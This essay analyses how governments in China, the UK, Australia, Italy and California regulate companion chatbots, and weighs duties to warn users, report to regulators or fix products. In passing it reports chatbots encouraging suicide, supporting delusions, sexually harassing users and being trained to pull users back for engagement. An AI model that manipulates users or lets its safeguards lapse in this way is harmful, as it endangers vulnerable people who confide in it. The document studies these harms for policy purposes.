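Human takeover would be expensive for a large service. Estimates OpenAI published in October 2025 implied that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending half an hour with each of them would take 600,000 hours a week, or 15,000 employees working 40 hours each. ChatGPT's growth since then and false alarms would add to the total. A company forced to pay for this would be tempted to set its detector to miss more people in danger, though the cost doesn't justify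 leaving them with a chatbot.

The draft also covered how users end a conversation, which none of the three American bills mentions. It required emotional companion services to provide an easy way to exit and barred them from obstructing users who asked to leave. This would prohibit at least the most aggressive appeals to stay that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

China requires status disclosures, time triggers and interventions. The draft did not require companies to publish the level of dependence or distress at which they step in, so a user could learn that level only by reaching it. Complying also intrudes considerably on users' privacy, because a company has to keep judging their emotional state.

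### The United Kingdom and Australia

The UK's Online Safety Act regulates some chatbots but was not written for them. Ofcom, the regulator, says it covers services that let users share chatbots they have made, such as Character.AI, and chatbots that search the live web. A private companion chatbot with neither feature can fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap by making all chatbots follow the Act's rules on illegal content, including content that encourages suicide.

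The Act mostly requires companies to reduce harmful content rather than warn about it, but one of its duties is close to a threshold disclosure. A service that uses automated detection to meet its duties on illegal content must explain clearly and accessibly in its terms of service what kind of technology it uses, when it uses it and how it works. A chatbot service covered by the Act might therefore have to tell users that software scans their chats for encouragement of suicide. It probably wouldn't have to disclose the cut-off for flagging a chat, and few people read terms of service before confiding in a companion chatbot.

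In Australia, online safety codes have applied to AI companions since 9 March 2026. Industry groups drafted the codes, and the national regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered them, which makes them enforceable. Companies whose chatbots could produce pornography, or material that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, must keep children from accessing it and must check users' ages where the risk is high. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million.

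These codes require an intervention based on the user's age and the type of content. They do not depend on users understanding a notice, which is an advantage because there is little evidence that notices work. But they do little for an adult whose chatbot starts to support a delusion that involves none of the listed material.

### Italy's actions against Replika and DeepSeek

In February 2023, before any of these rules applied, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited risks to children and emotionally fragile people, and found that the app had no real age check. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million.

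The authority fined Luka under privacy law because it found that the company had lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data, had explained that use poorly and had failed to check users' ages. Luka could have fixed all three problems without changing how Replika behaved in a long conversation. The case shows that a regulator can stop a companion chatbot quickly under a general law, but it created no duty to warn about the chatbot's replies.

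Another Italian case came closer to requiring a risk warning. In 2025 the competition and consumer authority investigated DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, over whether it warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings. It used ordinary consumer law, which applies to any trader who leaves out information that people need. The case concerned false information from a general assistant, not harm from a companion chatbot, but a company that knows its safeguards weaken in long conversations and lets people use its chatbot without telling them is also leaving out information users would want.

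## Should the duty be to warn users, to inform regulators or to fix the product?

Companies should probably have all three duties, with fixing the product first. A fix protects people who would never read a notice. But no company can yet stop every conversation from turning harmful, so users still need to know about the remaining risk. Someone outside the company also needs to check that the fix worked.

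### Warning users

The argument for warning users is that the company knows more about its chatbot than they do. Someone deciding whether to act on a chatbot's advice about medication would want to know that its replies may be less reliable than they were a month ago. If the company knows this and the user doesn't, the user hasn't really consented to the risk, even if most people would carry on anyway. Similarly, a surgeon has to tell patients about a serious risk, although most of them go ahead with the operation.

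People other than the user can also act on a warning. If warnings about companion chatbots had been common, Sewell Setzer's therapist might have asked whether he used one.

A company could describe the conditions in which its model tends to fail, even though the turning point differs from one conversation to the next. Critics can object that this variation leaves the company with nothing precise to disclose, but skiers find avalanche forecasts useful even when the forecasts can't identify the slope that will slide.

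A harder objection to answer is that a person in a delusional spiral may be the least able to act on a notice, or may take it as more evidence for the delusion. The best reply is to warn people earlier, when they sign up or turn on memory, and to let them choose someone the company can contact later. But this only helps people who take the warning seriously while they are well, and few people expect to become delusional. No published trial has tested such a warning in a companion chatbot. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that trigger warnings on upsetting material don't always work and may make people more anxious before they see it.

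A warning can also shift blame to the user. Under the Florida rules in the Garcia case, a person who already knew the risk loses a failure-to-warn claim, so a company could gain some legal protection by adding a one-sentence warning without changing its chatbot. California's Adam's Law (SB 1119) partly guards against this because its duties add to those in other laws, according to the text on GovBuddy. A company that gives every required notice can therefore still be liable for a dangerous design. But that clause doesn't stop the company from telling a jury that the user saw the notice and kept chatting. Any legislature that requires a warning should decide whether the company can use it as a defence.

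### Informing regulators and researchers

Regulators can use information that would be useless to most users. For example, GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on OpenAI's self-harm test. A regulator who knew this early enough could have asked for an explanation before the newer model became ChatGPT's default.

From July 2027, Adam's Law will require something like this for children. Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, a company that allows child users must assess the risks to them. It must describe its methods and summarise its test results for each kind of harm the law covers, including physical harm and severe psychological harm. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. It must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds.

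A company must do a new assessment after any "substantial modification", even if the model's name stays the same. The term covers any update that materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it does it. The change that Kirgis and colleagues found in GPT-5 between August and October 2025 would probably qualify. The law doesn't specify how long test conversations must be, so a company could test 15-turn chats and miss a decline that starts after 300 messages. But it would then struggle to show that it had looked for foreseeable risks.

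An independent auditor later checks whether the company has followed the law, including how it tested its safeguards. A chatbot released before 2029 needs its first audit by 1 January 2029, and one released later needs it before release. The company then needs another audit every two years, and also before any substantial modification that its own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. That probably includes Replika's maker and most other companion-chatbot specialists, so the early audits would mainly cover the big general assistants.

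The law also requires "a public incident reporting mechanism", through which outsiders can report incidents to the company. If the company learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must preserve the relevant records for at least three years and notify a parent if practicable. It doesn't have to tell the state. By contrast, a drug company must report a serious and unexpected side effect to the US Food and Drug Administration within 15 days.

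California's earlier law, SB 243, does require companies to report some information to the state, and it covers adults. From July 2027, companies must tell the Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and describe their protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The office must publish the data. But the number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. A company whose chatbot made 900 referrals would report the same figure whether 1,000 people needed one or 9,000 did.

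Moore and colleagues want companies to share much more, through secure repositories where independent researchers and public health authorities could study anonymised cases of harm. Companies would also contribute borderline cases, where someone's use looked worrying but nobody reported harm. These cases would provide the comparison that the study of 19 harmed users lacked. If flattery were as common in borderline cases as in harmful ones, it would be a poor warning sign. The researchers also want companies to publish their safety experiments in peer-reviewed journals or conferences, whatever the results.

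Privacy is the main difficulty with this proposal. Even with the person's name removed, 20,000 intimate messages can still identify them through details such as their job, divorce or illness. Moore and colleagues removed identifying details from their own logs and still won't release them in full. A repository could give most researchers only the labels and scores for each message, and let a few approved ones read the text on a secure computer.

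| Information | Who receives it | What they learn | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1119 risk assessment | The company's auditor | Test results, methods and safeguards | The company need not publish it or send it to the state |
| SB 1119 audit | California's attorney general | A summary, or the full report if there is cause to request it | Trade secrets and private details; the state can't release the report |
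| SB 1119 audit | The public | A high-level summary on the company's website | The rest of the report |
| SB 1119 incident reports | The company and, by 2028, the attorney general | Outsiders' complaints | The law requires no publication |
| SB 243 annual report | The Office of Suicide Prevention, which publishes the data | Number of crisis referrals, and protocols | Users' identities |
| Moore and colleagues' proposal | Independent researchers and health authorities | Harmful and borderline cases | Users' identities |

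Confidentiality may make companies more candid with their auditors, but it may also prevent a parent choosing between two chatbots from finding out which one stays safer in a long conversation. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the scores but keep the test prompts secret, since a company that knew the prompts could train its model to pass them.

### Fixing the product

Voinea and colleagues argue that chatbot companies are morally responsible for harms that a reasonably prudent person could foresee and take steps to prevent. They compare chatbots with novels and video games, whose makers have less control over such harms. Once *The Sorrows of Young Werther* was in print, Goethe could do little about readers who might imitate its hero's suicide. Game companies can do more. Riot Games, for example, monitors abusive behaviour in League of Legends and intervenes. A chatbot company has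 more control still, because it can monitor individual conversations as they happen and update the chatbot after release. Replika's maker updated its chatbots to cut back erotic role-play after they had sexually harassed users.

Voinea and colleagues argue that companies can foresee some harms from a chatbot's design alone, so their responsibility doesn't come only from monitoring chats. If it did, a company could reduce its share by deleting every chat unread. A company can expect some users to become attached to a chatbot that claims to have missed them, even if it can't know which ones. Pre-release tests also reveal risks without anyone reading private conversations.

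A duty of care requires companies to take reasonable precautions, so it can apply even if nobody knows how to make a chatbot that never fails. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became more protective as Lee's conversation went on, which makes it harder for a competitor whose model became less protective to call that unavoidable. If a chatbot keeps causing grave and foreseeable harm despite serious efforts to fix it, Voinea and colleagues think the responsible choice may be to limit its release or withdraw it.

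As a fix, Moore and colleagues propose that general-purpose chatbots shouldn't claim to be sentient or express romantic or platonic interest in users. This would also prevent some harmless fiction. They answer that one of their participants began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. The risk is real, but one case doesn't show how common it is, and many adults enjoy romantic fiction without losing track of what is real.

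### Two policy groups on how to require a fix

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to write a duty of care toward minors into law. Companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms when they design, develop and operate chatbots. They would also have to test for child safety and publish the results, so the public would learn more than it will under Adam's Law.

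The group makes this case because it distrusts voluntary promises. It points out that large AI companies kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Leaked documents also showed Meta training chatbots to message users first, partly to improve "re-engagement". Even if the large companies behave well, teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards. The last point is the best argument for a law, because a voluntary standard doesn't bind companies that never sign up to it.

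The group also argues that a duty of care would probably have led OpenAI to catch the failures that Common Sense Media found in ChatGPT for Teens, which didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. Whether it would have done so depends on the tests used, because a company that checked only the first reply to a suicidal message might have passed its own assessment.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation prefers narrower rules. In the foundation's August report, Ambrose accepts that recent deaths show a need for regulation but objects to bills with "nebulous definitions" of harm. The report recommends transparency, safeguards aimed at documented harms, and better tools for parents. Parents could set a "child flag" once on a device, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it, so not every user would need an age check. Ambrose also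 wants lawmakers to address children's conversations about suicide. The report advises against relying on warning labels, mandating time limits and scapegoating sycophancy.

The advantage of narrow rules is that a company can know in advance whether it is following them. Under a duty of care, it may not know until a jury decides, after someone has died. But a rule about suicide wouldn't help a teenager whose chatbot supports a delusion, and lawmakers would have to keep adding rules as new failures appeared. A duty of care covers a new failure as soon as it becomes foreseeable.

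Parental tools are similarly limited, because a parent can restrict a child to an hour a day but can't retrain a model whose safeguards weaken. Ambrose emphasizes transparency, but the only disclosure in the report's summary of recommendations concerns paid content. Requiring companies to publish the results of long-conversation tests would fit the approach well.

### Can the government compel a warning?

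The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to compelled speech, which means the state must show a compelling goal and no less restrictive way to achieve it, and few laws pass this test. A more lenient test applies only to factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech. It comes from *Zauderer* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer's advertisement to mention that clients who lost might owe costs.

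The most relevant recent case concerns a Colorado law requiring social media platforms to tell users under 18 how social media affects the developing brain and young people's health. A platform could comply by showing a pop-up after an hour's use in a day or during late-night use, and repeating it every half hour. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge William Martínez blocked the requirement at the request of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Snap.

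Martínez found that the law would make companies give opinions on a matter of social, political and scientific concern. Companies could choose their own words, but he found that this didn't matter because they still had to speak. Colorado Public Radio's *Federal court pauses Colorado law requiring social media warnings for younger users* (2025) reports that he suggested less restrictive options: the state could encourage companies to warn minors voluntarily or find a way to warn them itself.

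Utah, 42 other states and the District of Columbia asked an appeals court to reverse the decision. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026), California defended the messages as "fact-based notices" about products. But Colorado dropped its appeal on 2 December 2026, according to *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026) from WLF, a legal group that had filed a brief against the law. The appeals court therefore won't settle the question, and the order doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

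NetChoice has also sued New York (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*) and is challenging California's warning labels (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*). In its Minnesota case, NetChoice argues that the mental health effects of social media are the subject of "intense scholarly and social debate" (MediaPost, 2026, *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law*).

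### Would a threshold warning pass?

Martínez's order quotes a definition of "uncontroversial" that helps judge chatbot warnings. A statement is uncontroversial only if there is no good-faith scientific or evidentiary dispute about whether it is true and it is not an integral part of a live political or moral debate.

A general warning about delusions would probably fail this test, and a notice that employees may read a chat should pass. A threshold warning about the model's behaviour is harder to judge. Suppose a company had to tell users, "In our tests, this chatbot discouraged self-harm less often after 350 earlier messages." This avoids the general dispute about AI and mental health, but a true statement can still mislead. In 2023, a federal appeals court rejected a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, including a version that accurately reported both an international agency's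 concern and the US regulator's contrary view. A chatbot company could object that its test used unusually difficult conversations, so the warning would make ordinary use sound dangerous. The notice would then have to explain what the company tested, but users would be less likely to read a longer notice.

The lenient test would apply only if the notice also counted as commercial speech. In close cases, courts ask whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. The Colorado notices met none of these conditions. A threshold warning would at least refer to a particular product. Putting it on the subscription page would tie it more closely to a sale, and people can also weigh a risk better there than in the middle of a crisis.

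Reports to regulators can raise the same problem. In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California reviewed a state law requiring online businesses to assess a product's risks to children before launch and plan how to reduce them. The court found that the law compelled companies to give opinions about harmful content, even though the state received the reports only on request. Companies could use that ruling against the similar-looking risk assessments in Adam's Law. California could reply that it is asking for test results about a company's own product rather than opinions about what other people post. That is a stronger argument, but the law also covers "severe" psychological harm, which takes some judgement to assess.

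A duty to fix the product doesn't require the company to say anything, but it may restrict what the chatbot produces. If courts decide that a chatbot's output is protected speech, they could strike down a ban on flattery. A rule requiring a company's existing safeguards to work as well on the 400th message as on the first would be easier to defend, because the company would still choose what those safeguards prevent.

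### Should adults and children get the same protection?

Courts have recently given states some room to restrict children's use of social media. In June, an appeals court revived Ohio's requirement that under-16s get parental consent (Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio’s Social Media Limits for Minors*, 2026). Another let Florida enforce its restrictions (Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*). A Nebraska judge blocked age checks and parental consent but allowed a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's account (MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*, 2026). However, these cases mostly concern access, and the judge blocked the Colorado notices even though they were only for minors.

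There are good reasons to restrict children more than adults, since children are less able to judge a risk and a parent can sometimes decide for them. An adult who wants to talk to a chatbot for six hours, or have a romance with one, should usually be free to do so. That freedom is a reason to tell adults more about the product, because nobody else will make the decision for them.

Adults need a chatbot's safeguards as much as children do. Six of the seven people at the centre of the November 2025 suits against OpenAI were adults. The four participants in Moore and colleagues' study who gave their ages were between 30 and 55. A chatbot that begins to encourage suicide after several hundred messages is defective whoever is using it. Companies should therefore have the same duty to fix such failures for adults as for children, while session limits and parental alerts should apply only to children.

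### Putting the duties in order

Suppose a company finds before release that its chatbot discourages self-harm in 90% of the replies where it should, but in only 75% after 400 messages. The company should first try to fix this by retraining the model, limiting what it remembers or handing the conversation to a steadier model. If that raises the 75% figure to 88%, the company could release the chatbot, give both figures to an auditor and tell users that its crisis replies are slightly less reliable in very long chats. Reports of harm after release would show whether the test had missed something.

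If the figure stayed at 75%, a warning shouldn't be enough. The company could cap the length of conversations or delay the release. The order of the duties matters because a warning costs far less than the other two, and a company that can choose will usually choose the warning.

California's new law follows roughly this order, but only for children. A company that bars minors doesn't have to carry out the risk assessment or the audit, so it could offer adults a companion chatbot it has never tested in a long conversation.
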